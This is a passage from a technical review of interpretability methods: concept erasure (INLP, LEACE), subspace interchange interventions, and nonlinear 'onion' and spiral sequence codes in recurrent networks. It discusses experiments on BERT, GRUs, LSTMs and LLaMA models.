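A researcher can also remove a variable and check whether the network still performs its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this test of use in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated both steps on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the edited activations to the rest of the network.

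In one experiment, BERT's final activations were used to identify each word of a sentence that the model could see in full. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the activations lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after removing the same number of random directions. Supplying the correct tags as extra inputs and retraining the final step raised accuracy to 97.3%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after), although a linear probe could read this information with 85.1% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

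INLP removes a lot besides its target. Elazar and colleagues needed 264 directions for the coarse tags and 738 for grammatical relations, out of 768 dimensions. *LEACE* gives an exact alternative, the smallest edit that makes all the class means equal and so leaves a linear probe nothing to use:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}P\,W(h-\bar h).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, this exact edit removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and the exact edit did the most at layer 11, so the apparent location of the effect also depended on the method.

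The edit is small enough to apply at every layer in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information this way from LLaMA-7B, a language model, raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. So the model seems to rely on part-of-speech information that can be read linearly. But a cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which shows that damage to other information can look like dependence on the variable.

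*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original BERT experiments. In two of them, removing random directions hurt the model more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP could not show whether BERT used the property. The exact method passed this check in all three. Removing coarse tags with it lowered accuracy only from 94.1% to 90.2%, although a linear probe could no longer read the tags. Much of the 32-point drop in the original study therefore probably came from other information that INLP had removed along with the tags.

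Even exact linear erasure can't remove either bit alone in the toy network with two bits on one axis. Both classes of $B$ have a mean of zero, so $P$ is zero and the edit changes nothing. The network still outputs $B$ correctly on every input, and a careless researcher would conclude that it doesn't use $B$. Erasing $A$ also destroys $B$, because the classes of $A$ have means of +2 and −2, and the edit can make them equal only by setting every activation to zero.

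### When behavior survives erasure

Suppose the network still performs well after an erasure, and a nonlinear probe can still read the variable. The network may be using a nonlinear code, or the erasure may have left a linear copy behind. Jiang illustrates this with an activation that holds the same bit twice, $h=(y,y)$. If the probe reads the first number and we set that number to zero, the activation becomes $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a new linear probe can read the bit perfectly from the second number. Whether the network's answer changes depends only on which copy later layers read.

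In Jiang's experiments, small networks tracked a quantity, such as bracket depth or whether the number of ones so far was odd. After Jiang removed a single probe direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then applied INLP to two pretrained models, which lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Some representations had looked irrelevant only because the single-direction test had barely changed them.

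Language models contain such copies. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) estimated how much information BERT's activations hold about a word's depth in its sentence's syntax tree. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, one half of the activation held 2.7 nats (a unit of information, like bits), while the other half held 2.8, as did the two halves together. A probe may learn to read one copy while the network uses the other, in which case an edit guided by the probe has no effect.

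Tucker and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding random parts of the activation during training, which forced their probes to use every copy. Edits guided by ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on the original BERT, while edits guided by the new probes had much larger effects. They also found signs that some fine-tuned models use grammatical structure where earlier tests had found none. Their probes were nonlinear, so using a nonlinear probe isn't enough to prevent a researcher from choosing the wrong copy.

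These explanations predict different results. If a new linear probe works at the edited site, the erasure was incomplete. Exact erasure rules out a linear copy at that site, at least on the data used to fit the erasure, but the network may still have a copy at another position. If swapping the full state at the site has no effect, the network is probably getting the variable from elsewhere. If the swap does have an effect, the site may hold a nonlinear code for the variable, or only the information that later layers combine to compute it. In BERT, for example, a word's identity largely determines its part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, linear probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

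Researchers can also try to erase the nonlinear information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) comes close on short biographies. After its edit, three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted a person's gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points better than always guessing the more common one, while accuracy on profession stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%. But such results hold only for the probes tested. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a variable from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. Some nonlinear erasers also return a vector of a different size, which researchers can't put back into the network (*MANCE*, 2026).

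A check that takes less work is to split the data by another variable, as with the two players' turns in Othello-GPT. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) did this with edited activations and found that a concept could be nearly unreadable over the whole dataset but readable within each class of the main task.

### Hierarchical reasoning models

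Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, used most of these tests on one network, a hierarchical reasoning model. This small recurrent transformer has 27 million parameters and refines its answer to a puzzle over up to 16 steps. It has a high-level state, from which it reads the answer, and a low-level state that it updates more often. Each state holds 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle grid.

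Rodrigues and Kang studied how the model solves Sudoku puzzles and finds paths through mazes. They set whole states to zero, replaced them with states from a different puzzle (the "donor"), and removed individual probe directions and groups of 50 features found by a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct Sudoku cells and the share of valid maze paths.

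| Intervention | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Set the high-level state to zero at the last step | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| Set the low-level state to zero at any one step | no worse than −1.0 | no worse than −4.5 |
| Use a donor's high-level state at the last step | −66.7 | −26 |
| Use a donor's low-level state | −0.1 at the last step | −43 to −56 |
| Remove a probe direction | small, similar to a random direction | small, similar to a random direction |
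| Remove the 50 most active autoencoder features | −3.6 (random features: −3.4) | −3.0 (random features: −3.4) |

The full-state results show that the high-level state carries the solution in Sudoku. Replacing it with a donor's state moved the model's answer toward the donor's puzzle and even made the model overwrite some of the digits it had been given. In mazes, the low-level state carries the path while the model is working on it. Replacing that state with a donor's ruined about half of the paths, but setting it to zero did little harm, so removal alone would have made it look unimportant. The model can probably rebuild a missing state because it reads the puzzle again at every update, whereas a donor's state supplies a wrong path that the model doesn't fully correct.

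Linear probes could read many task variables from both states. For Sudoku, they detected at the last step whether a digit broke the row, column or box rule with 87% to 88% accuracy. Removing the probe directions had about as little effect as removing random ones, so Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role. The result supports that conclusion for the individual directions, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the variables, because removing one direction usually leaves the variable readable, as Jiang found. Sudoku probe directions for the same variable from different training runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71, so the variable can be read along more than one direction. This suggests that it would also stay readable after one direction was removed.

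A nonlinear code for the rule violations is unlikely to explain why removing directions had only a weak effect. On Sudoku, a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers improved average accuracy by 0.68 points for the high-level state and lowered it by 0.08 points for the low-level state, and no variable gained more than 1.9 points. Linear copies that remained after the removal could explain the weak effect, and so could an algorithm that never uses the violations as separate quantities.

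The maze results look more promising. Nonlinear probes on the low-level state gained up to 17.4 points, mostly on whether the predicted path connects the start to the goal, and the donor swaps show that this state matters. But the size of the gain is doubtful, because Rodrigues and Kang report a linear accuracy of 92.3% for this variable at the last step, and adding 17.4 points would exceed 100%. If the largest gain was for connectivity, the two figures must come from different steps or different data.

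The donor swaps replace the whole route, so they can't show whether the model uses connectivity as a separate variable. A nonlinear probe could compute connectivity from a stored route even if the model never does.

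## What happened when a network solved its task but no subspace swap worked?

The clearest case of a linear search missing stored information comes from small recurrent networks. Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained networks to repeat short sequences of symbols in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). The two smallest sizes repeated 95% and 97% of new sequences without a mistake. But when the researchers searched for linear subspaces that held the individual symbols and swapped their contents, the swaps produced the expected output 0% of the time. The symbols had to be in each network's state vector, because all information about the input passes through it.

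### The repeat task

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update their state after each one. The input was a random sequence of one to nine tokens from an alphabet of 30 symbols, followed by a special token that marked the start of the repeat phase. The network then had to output the sequence in the same order. At each step of this phase, it received the token it had just output as input, and this feedback turns out to be very important.

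Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes on a million sequences. The smallest networks had 48 numbers in their state and the largest had 1,024. They tested the networks on 5,000 sequences not in the training set, and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right.

### One subspace per token

Csordás and colleagues first hypothesized that the state stores the token at each position in its own linear subspace. Standard DAS requires the researcher to choose the size of the subspace in advance, but nobody knew how many dimensions each position would take up. Late positions occur only in long sequences, so a network might give them fewer dimensions than early ones. They therefore used a variant that also learns the sizes. After the usual rotation, an assignment matrix assigns each rotated coordinate to one of the nine positions or to none, and gradient descent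 trains the rotation and the assignment together while the network stays frozen. The unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the length of the sequence.

For each test, they drew a target sequence and picked each position with probability one half. The source had the target's tokens at the picked positions and random tokens elsewhere, while the base had random tokens at the picked positions and the target's tokens elsewhere. For example, if the target is *b d a c* and the first and third positions are picked, the base might be *k d m c* and the source *b p a r*. Swapping the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base should make the network output *b d a c*.

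| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps of single-token subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swaps of token-pair subspaces | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude-based edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The search found a working subspace swap at the two largest network sizes but mostly failed at the four smaller ones, even though networks of all sizes could do the task.

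### Pairs of tokens

A failed swap can mean that the hypothesized algorithm is wrong, so Csordás and colleagues considered another, in which the network might have stored pairs of neighboring tokens. With feedback, a network that has just output *d* could find the stored pair that starts with *d* and output its second token. This can't be the whole algorithm, because it becomes ambiguous when a token occurs twice, and about 74% of random nine-token sequences contain a repeat. But the network might combine it with something else.

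Every token except the first and last in a sequence belongs to two pairs, so changing one of these tokens means swapping two subspaces. The source must have the same neighboring tokens as the base, or the swap would change them too. Csordás and colleagues changed only one token per test here, because swapping many pairs would have replaced most of the state.

Pairs explained the 256-unit networks (97%) and about half of the swaps at 128 units. At 48 and 64 units the score was 1%.

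### Gates that close gradually

The third hypothesis came from looking at how the networks write to their state. A GRU computes its new state as

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is new content based on the current token and the old state, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A gate near 1 overwrites the coordinate and a gate near 0 leaves it as it was.

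In the 1,024-unit network, the gates close sharply, at different times for different coordinates. A coordinate whose gate closes right after the third token keeps what it stored, so a group of these coordinates forms a subspace for position 3. In the 64-unit network, all the gates close slowly and together, so every token goes into the same coordinates, each at a smaller scale than the one before. If $u_t$ depended only on the current token, for example, gates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would leave the first three tokens in the state at scales of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.10.

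This suggested that the small networks encode a token's identity in a vector's direction and the token's position in the vector's length. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because reading it means peeling off one layer at a time.

### Peeling a small onion

An onion with two possible tokens, + and −, fits in a single number. Let + add 1 and − subtract 1, and multiply the contribution by 1 at the first position, 0.4 at the second and 0.16 at the third. The sequence (+, −, +) becomes

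$$1-0.4+0.16=0.76.$$

To read it back, take the sign of the number, subtract that token's contribution and repeat:

| Position | Value left | Token read | Contribution to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | + | 1 |
| 2 | −0.24 | − | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.16 | + | 0.16 |

This works because the later scales always add up to less than the current one, so the outermost token decides the sign. A GRU could output the dominant token, receive it back as input and subtract its contribution from the state, leaving the next token dominant. Csordás and colleagues also built a toy network designed to work this way, with the same factor of 0.4, and it learned the repeat task perfectly in all five training runs.

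Now suppose we want to change only the second token, from − to +. The target (+, +, +) has the value 1.56. A source such as (−, +, +) has the right second token but the value −0.44, so a subspace swap can't reach 1.56, for the same reason as in the toy network with two bits on one axis. We can reach it by adding the difference between the two tokens at the scale of the second position, which is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

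### The edit

The edit for the trained networks has the same form. To replace the old token at position $j$ with a new one, it computes

$$h'=h+s_j\odot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}),\qquad s_j=g\odot\gamma^{\,j}+\beta j+b.$$

Each of the 30 tokens has a vector $e$, learned for the edit and separate from the network's own token vectors. The vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are also learned, and give each coordinate its own curve for how the scale changes with position. The exponential term $\gamma^{\,j}$ is meant to capture the shrinking layers.

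The edited network produced exactly the right sequence 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64. As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, and accuracy dropped to 21%, roughly what an edit might score if its scale fit only one or two positions. With these settings the scale still rises by 1 with each position, so the control shows that the learned dependence on position matters, but it doesn't compare the edit with one that ignores position.

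Although the edit uses no source input, Csordás and colleagues show that it amounts to an interchange intervention with a nonlinear alignment map. The map splits the state into a vector for each token and a remainder. The intervention swaps one token's vector, and the inverse map adds the vectors and the remainder back together. The map is only approximately invertible because it sometimes misidentifies a token.

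The onion encoding is nonlinear by the definition used here, which depends on swaps, but an onion state is still a sum of vectors, one for each token at its position. In the terms used earlier for superposition, the tokens are linearly represented but not linearly accessible. Someone who knows the old token, the new token and the position can replace one token with the other by adding a fixed vector. Swapping a subspace doesn't work because no subspace belongs to a single position.

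### Was the search too weak?

DAS might have failed to find subspaces that were there. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained a second set of GRUs without feedback, giving them only a blank token at each step of the repeat phase. The table compares both kinds of network at 64 units and includes results from several probes that had to recover the whole sequence from the state.

| 64-unit networks | With feedback | Without feedback |
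|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 97% | 100% |
| Swaps of single-token subspaces | 0% | 37% |
| Swaps of token-pair subspaces | 1% | 95% |
| Magnitude-based edit | 87% | 41% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
| Nonlinear probe (multilayer perceptron) | 4% | 95% |
| GRU probe without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| GRU probe with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe (peels off tokens) | 97% | 96% |

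Pair swaps worked 95% of the time in the networks without feedback, so the search can find subspaces in a state of this size. That makes the 1% success rate in the networks with feedback much more informative. The 1% rate also counts against single-token subspaces, even though the single-token search did poorly in both kinds of network. If every token had its own subspace, the pair test would succeed too, because the extra subspaces it swaps hold neighboring tokens that are the same in the base and the source.

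The control doesn't help at 48 units, because pair swaps worked only 18% of the time in the networks without feedback, and those networks had more trouble with the task. The evidence that no suitable subspace exists is therefore stronger at 64 units than at 48.

The same comparison shows that a shortage of space can't fully explain the onion code. Csordás and colleagues point out that storing each position separately requires the network to distinguish about 300 directions (more exactly, 30 × 9 = 270) in a 64-dimensional space, while an onion needs only 30 directions at different scales. But the 64-unit networks without feedback had no more space, and they learned a code that linear probes can mostly read. The small networks with feedback seem to have learned onions because feedback gave them a way to decode one.

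### A probe gap of three points

In the 64-unit networks with feedback, the linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and the multilayer perceptron 4%. A researcher who looked for a nonlinear code by measuring the probe gap would have found 3 percentage points and might have concluded that the state didn't hold the sequence at all. Across all the sizes, the gap looks like this:

| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
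|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Nonlinear probe | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe gap (points) | 1 | 3 | 24 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The linear and nonlinear probes differ by 1 point in both the smallest and the largest networks. In the largest, this is because the linear probe already recovers nearly everything, while in the smallest both probes fail. A small gap therefore rules out a nonlinear code only if the probes succeed. If both score low, the researcher should re-examine the network's behavior.

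Csordás and colleagues overstate their result when they write that it is "impossible" to decode an onion without feedback. The GRU probe with feedback starts from the state alone and then takes its own outputs as input, so it is a function of the state, and a large enough feedforward network could imitate it. The experiment shows that the probes they trained without feedback didn't learn to do so. The useful probe was built around a guess about how the network encodes the sequence. It picks the dominant token with a small classifier, subtracts that token's vector at the scale for its position, and repeats.

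The scoring method probably also hides part of the gap. The linear probe's 1% must refer to complete sequences, since guessing a single token out of 30 would be right 3% of the time. This is a harsh measure. In the one-number onion with three positions, a threshold reads the first token perfectly, the second 75% of the time and the third 62.5%. But three thresholds cut the line into only four intervals, so a linear probe can get at most four of the eight sequences entirely right. With nine positions, it could get at most 10 of 512 sequences right, or 2%, while still reading the first token without error.

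The trained networks may be similar. If errors were independent, whole-sequence scores of 1% and 4% on six tokens would mean that about 46% and 58% of individual tokens were correct. Scoring each position separately could have revealed a gap, and a steady decline from the first position to the last would have hinted at layers.

### The edit also works on linear codes

The magnitude-based edit scored 94% to 95% on the two largest network sizes, where swaps show that each position has its own subspace. It also scored 92% or more on networks without feedback that had at least 256 units. Someone who tested only this edit on a 512-unit network might have wrongly concluded that the network used an onion representation.

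This is because the scale $s_j$ in the formula is a vector, so it can be large in some coordinates and close to zero in others. If the network stores position 3 in its own group of coordinates, a good $s_3$ is large on that group and small elsewhere. The learned curves can't change arbitrarily sharply, but Csordás and colleagues suggest that many coordinates with different rates of decay can together imitate a sharp change. At 64 units without feedback, the imitation was poor (41%). The onion probe has the same problem, since it read 96% of sequences from those networks, where ordinary linear probes also did well.

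The evidence for an onion in the small networks is that an edit succeeded and a subspace search failed, though the same kind of search worked on comparable networks. But the edit doesn't show that a token keeps the same direction at every position, as it would in a pure onion. When coordinates shrink at different rates, the token's vector also turns as it gets shorter.

### Do the scores compare like with like?

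The tests in the first table differ in difficulty. The single-token test changes about half of the positions, while the pair test and the magnitude-based edit change one token. All three count only completely correct sequences. If swapping one token worked 80% of the time and errors were independent, swapping three would work only 51% of the time.

This matters most for the 256-unit networks. Their 18% on the single-token test would correspond to about 56% per token if three tokens changed, which looks much less like a failure. But it can't explain the small networks' failure. With one token changed in both tests, the 64-unit networks scored 1% for pair swaps and 87% for the edit.

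The edit still has an advantage over a subspace swap because the researcher specifies which token to remove and which to add, and both vectors come from a learned list. A swap has to get the new token from a real source state. The edit doesn't have more to fit, though. At 64 units it has 2,176 learned numbers, while a rotation of the state has 2,016 free parameters, not counting the assignment of coordinates to positions.

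### A follow-up with English words

In a later study, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) examined a network that repeats English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries two vectors from step to step, here with 128 numbers each. It had learned the 30,000 most frequent English words. In every test, the researchers replaced one phoneme, for example turning "plant" into "plint".

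| Old and new sequence | Single-position subspaces | Two-position subspaces | Onion edit | Spiral edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word to made-up word | 0.0% | 17.3% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Made-up word to word | 10.2% | 22.7% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Word to word | 56.8% | 70.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The ranking agrees with the GRU study, but subspace swaps no longer fail completely, working more than half the time when both sequences are real words. The 0.0% in the first row may be partly an artifact. Momeni and colleagues filled the rest of each source sequence with random phonemes, but the network was trained only on English words, so some source states may have been poor. The spiral edit had a similar weakness, and its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 86.6% when the test left out made-up words containing three-phoneme runs absent from the training words.

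The "spiral" corrects the onion by adding a rotation. Momeni and colleagues measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The size of the change shrank with position in trained networks, as in the onion, but not in untrained ones. The change for a given phoneme also rotated, pointing in nearly the same direction at neighboring positions and in almost unrelated directions at distant ones. The spiral edit therefore multiplies a shrinking scale by a rotation whose angle grows with position.

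Adding the rotation to a shrinking scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%, so rotation doesn't always help. A free scale vector for each position reached 77.3%, against 72.9% for the spiral in the same comparison, so the spiral describes the code well but not exactly. A scale that changes linearly did as well as the onion formula (65.8% against 65.0%), so the onion edit's success in this network isn't evidence for exponential decay.

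The result also depended on which of the LSTM's two vectors was edited. Editing only the cell state worked almost as well as editing both, but editing only the hidden state failed every time. Someone who had searched only the hidden state might have attributed the failure to a nonlinear code when the cause was searching the wrong vector. Momeni and colleagues studied a single trained network, so it isn't clear how common spirals are.

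### Transformers and state-space models

Nobody seems to have found an onion code in a transformer. Lee and colleagues list it only for GRUs in their table of exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, because large language models pack an enormous number of features into comparatively small vectors. But they tested neither, and they point out that an onion code is only good for reading a sequence in order or in reverse. A transformer can look back at any earlier position through attention, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector.

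Numerical precision is another limit. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token would have a scale of about 0.0007, but the 16-bit numbers commonly used for activations are at least 0.004 apart just below 1. The GRUs still learned onions at this precision, perhaps because many coordinates hold redundant copies.

For state-space models, the closest evidence comes from a different task. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied Mamba models that memorize key-value pairs. The state has no clear pattern by itself, but projecting it onto the vocabulary reveals the pairs. This result shows a compressed code, but not one that needs peeling.

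Several newer results show that networks often store sequences as sums, as in an onion representation. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to copy or reverse six tokens. When they replaced the final state with a sum of learned vectors, one for each token at its position, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average. Linear probes decoded nearly every position in the simple networks but did worse at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs. Lack of space probably doesn't explain this, since there were only 120 combinations of token and position for 256 coordinates. Some positions may have been stored at too small a scale to detect against the 6% of the variation that the sums didn't capture, but Zhang and McCoy didn't test this.

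McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that sums of this kind also closely approximate states in transformers, including seven large language models. Such a fit doesn't distinguish an onion from a linear code, because both are sums of this kind. In these sums, each position has its own vector, which combines with the token's vector. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can recover every token. If they are multiples of one another, such as 1, 0.4 and 0.16 times the same vector, the result is an onion and no linear map can separate the positions.

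A test of total length wouldn't settle the question either. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) disturbed the activations of Pythia language models by equal amounts, changing either their direction or their length. Changing the direction did 23 times as much damage to language modeling in a model with 410 million parameters and 57 times as much in one with 1.4 billion, though other model families behaved differently. These results don't rule out codes based on magnitude, because an onion depends on the relative sizes of its layers, which affect the direction of the sum. If token *a* is (1, 0) and token *b* is (0, 1), the sequence *ab* gives (1, 0.4) and *ba* gives (0.4, 1), two vectors of the same length that point in different directions.

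The sparse autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), partly a response to the onion result, may be a more suitable tool. Much like the onion probe, it picks the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts it, and repeats this on what is left. In the image models CLIP and DINOv2, it found features that standard sparse autoencoders missed. The standard ones could have missed them for reasons other than layering by scale, such as overlap between related concepts.

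## How do results change with subspace size, layer and position?

A failed subspace swap applies only to the subspace size, layer and position tested. The variable may need more dimensions than the search allowed, or the network may represent it at another layer or position. Both explanations are simpler than a nonlinear encoding, and a researcher can test them by repeating the search with larger subspaces and at other layers and positions.

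### When one direction is too few

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. In a suitable plane, day number $d$ sits near the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

A linear probe can read the day from this plane without error, because the probe computes a separate weighted sum for each day and each day lies farthest out in its own direction. But if later layers read the day from the angle, swapping a single direction can't transfer all seven days, because the swap only moves the base activation along a straight line. A line that misses the center covers less than half of all angles, and a line through the center covers only two.

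For example, let Monday be day 0 and swap the horizontal coordinate from Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), into Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78). The result is (−0.90, 0.78), which is closest in angle to Thursday. Swapping the horizontal coordinate gives the source's day for only 14 of the 42 ordered pairs of different days. Swapping both coordinates works every time, so the day has a linear encoding in the sense used here. After an earlier version of their paper set off a debate, Engels and colleagues clarified that they also consider these features linear in this sense, because they lie in a small flat subspace.

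Two separate variables, such as latitude and longitude, also fill a plane, but a search for single directions can find each of them. To distinguish the cases, Engels and colleagues rotate the plane to find the pair of axes with the least mutual information between the two coordinates. If the minimum is near zero, the plane splits into two independent variables. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the minimum was 0.95 bits.

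They then edited the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 combinations correctly and Llama 29. At the token for the day, they fitted a plane within the top five principal components, moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than swapping all five principal components. After the edit at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's.

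This edit is stronger than swapping only the plane, because the averaging also removes any other copies of the day. It doesn't test whether other variables survive. The main comparison doesn't include an edit of a single direction, so the case against one direction rests on geometry rather than measurement.

Such a swap can work even if the circle isn't continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the circle at layer 2. The model's behavior barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Adding a time of day to the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The circle therefore seems to represent seven separate values, even though swapping them requires a plane.

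### How large should the subspace be?

If a network represents each of a variable's $K$ values by adding a fixed vector to the activation, the differences between those vectors span at most $K-1$ dimensions. A subspace of that size is enough to transfer the variable, provided nothing else varies within it. The days of the week need at most six dimensions, the months 11 and a yes-or-no variable one. If a search fails at this size, a lack of dimensions doesn't explain the failure.

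*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) used DAS on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" in Llama-3.1-8B. It tested subspaces of one to eight dimensions for days and months, and up to 16 for hours and plain addition. The largest subspace usually worked best. This is weak evidence about how many dimensions the variables occupy, because training DAS only to change the target does not favor small subspaces. The tests for months also didn't reach 11 dimensions, although eight were enough for an IIA above 95% at the best site.

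Boundless DAS learns the subspace size during training, like the variant of DAS that Csordás and colleagues used. As *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes it, each rotated coordinate gets a soft weight that gradually moves to 0 or 1. Swaps can fail even when the learned subspace is large. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the method selected just over half of all dimensions for a carry in two versions of a model (2,137 and 2,102). On 64 new pairs of problems, the swaps produced the right answer once and eight times, respectively. Poor training could explain this, since a full rotation of about 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free parameters and there were only 1,024 training pairs.

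The peak of a sweep can also be noise. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used DAS to look for subspaces of one to 32 dimensions that encode whether a model's answer is correct, and concluded that correctness takes up at most five dimensions. But GPT-2's score barely changed with size, from 0.751 with one dimension to 0.762 with five and 0.735 with 32. These scores also measure whether a swap flips a classifier's prediction, not whether it changes the model's output.

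### Scoring the target and everything else

A larger subspace makes it easier to change the target variable but harder to leave other variables alone, so a sweep over sizes needs to score both. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this trade-off. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For example, suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Copying the continent subspace from the source into the base should change the answer to "Asia". If the base prompt is instead "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French".

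For a target attribute $A$ and the set $O$ of other attributes, the scores are

$$\text{Cause}=\Pr(\text{output for }A=\text{source's value}),$$

$$\text{Iso}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{A^*\in O}\Pr(\text{output for }A^*=\text{base's value}),$$

$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac12(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso}).$$

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B with subspaces from about 1% to about 50% of the dimensions. As the subspace grew, the Cause score generally rose and the Iso score fell. On entities not used in training, standard DAS had a Disentangle score of 56.5%. Training DAS to also keep the other attributes fixed raised this score to 60.1%, and raised the score on new prompt templates from 57.3% to 65.6%. Low isolation can therefore result from a training objective that doesn't include it.

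Averaging the Cause and Iso scores can hide opposite failures. Suppose the network answers every prompt correctly and the base and source differ in every attribute. An edit that does nothing scores 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, while a perfect full-state swap scores 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso, so both edits average 50%. If the base and source agree on each attribute with probability $q$, both edits average $(1+q)/2$, which is 75% for independent bits. It is therefore better to report the two scores separately and to test pairs whose values differ.

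Isolation is a fair test only for variables that can vary independently. If an intervention changes a city's country from France to Japan, its continent should change to Asia too, so that change isn't evidence against a subspace for country.

### What the curves should look like

Two toy activations show the difference between a low-dimensional linear code and a nonlinear one. In the first, the day of the week lies on a circle, and an unrelated bit has its own direction outside the circle's plane. The second comes from the earlier toy network, in which *A* sets the sign of a number and *B*, the target, sets its size. The table uses only pairs in which both variables differ.

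| Code | Swap | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day on a circle | nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| | one direction in the plane | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| | the plane | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | the whole activation | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| *B* on an axis shared with *A* | nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| | a direction at 45 degrees to the axis | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| | the whole axis | 100% | 0% | 50% |

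For the day, Cause and Iso are both high at some subspace size, and Iso drops only when the swapped subspace includes the other variable's direction. For *B*, every gain in Cause lowers Iso by the same amount, so their average stays at 50% whichever subspace we swap.

Real curves will be less clean, and the second pattern has other causes. A site may hold information that determines both variables, such as a city's identity, which later layers use to look up its country, language and time zone. Swapping that identity changes all three together. RAVEL's results across layers may reflect this. For a city's country, the Cause score was already fairly high at layer 8, but the Iso score rose from about 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher who tested only layer 8 could have mistaken what looks like an early stage of processing for a nonlinear encoding.

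### A variable that probes read and edits miss

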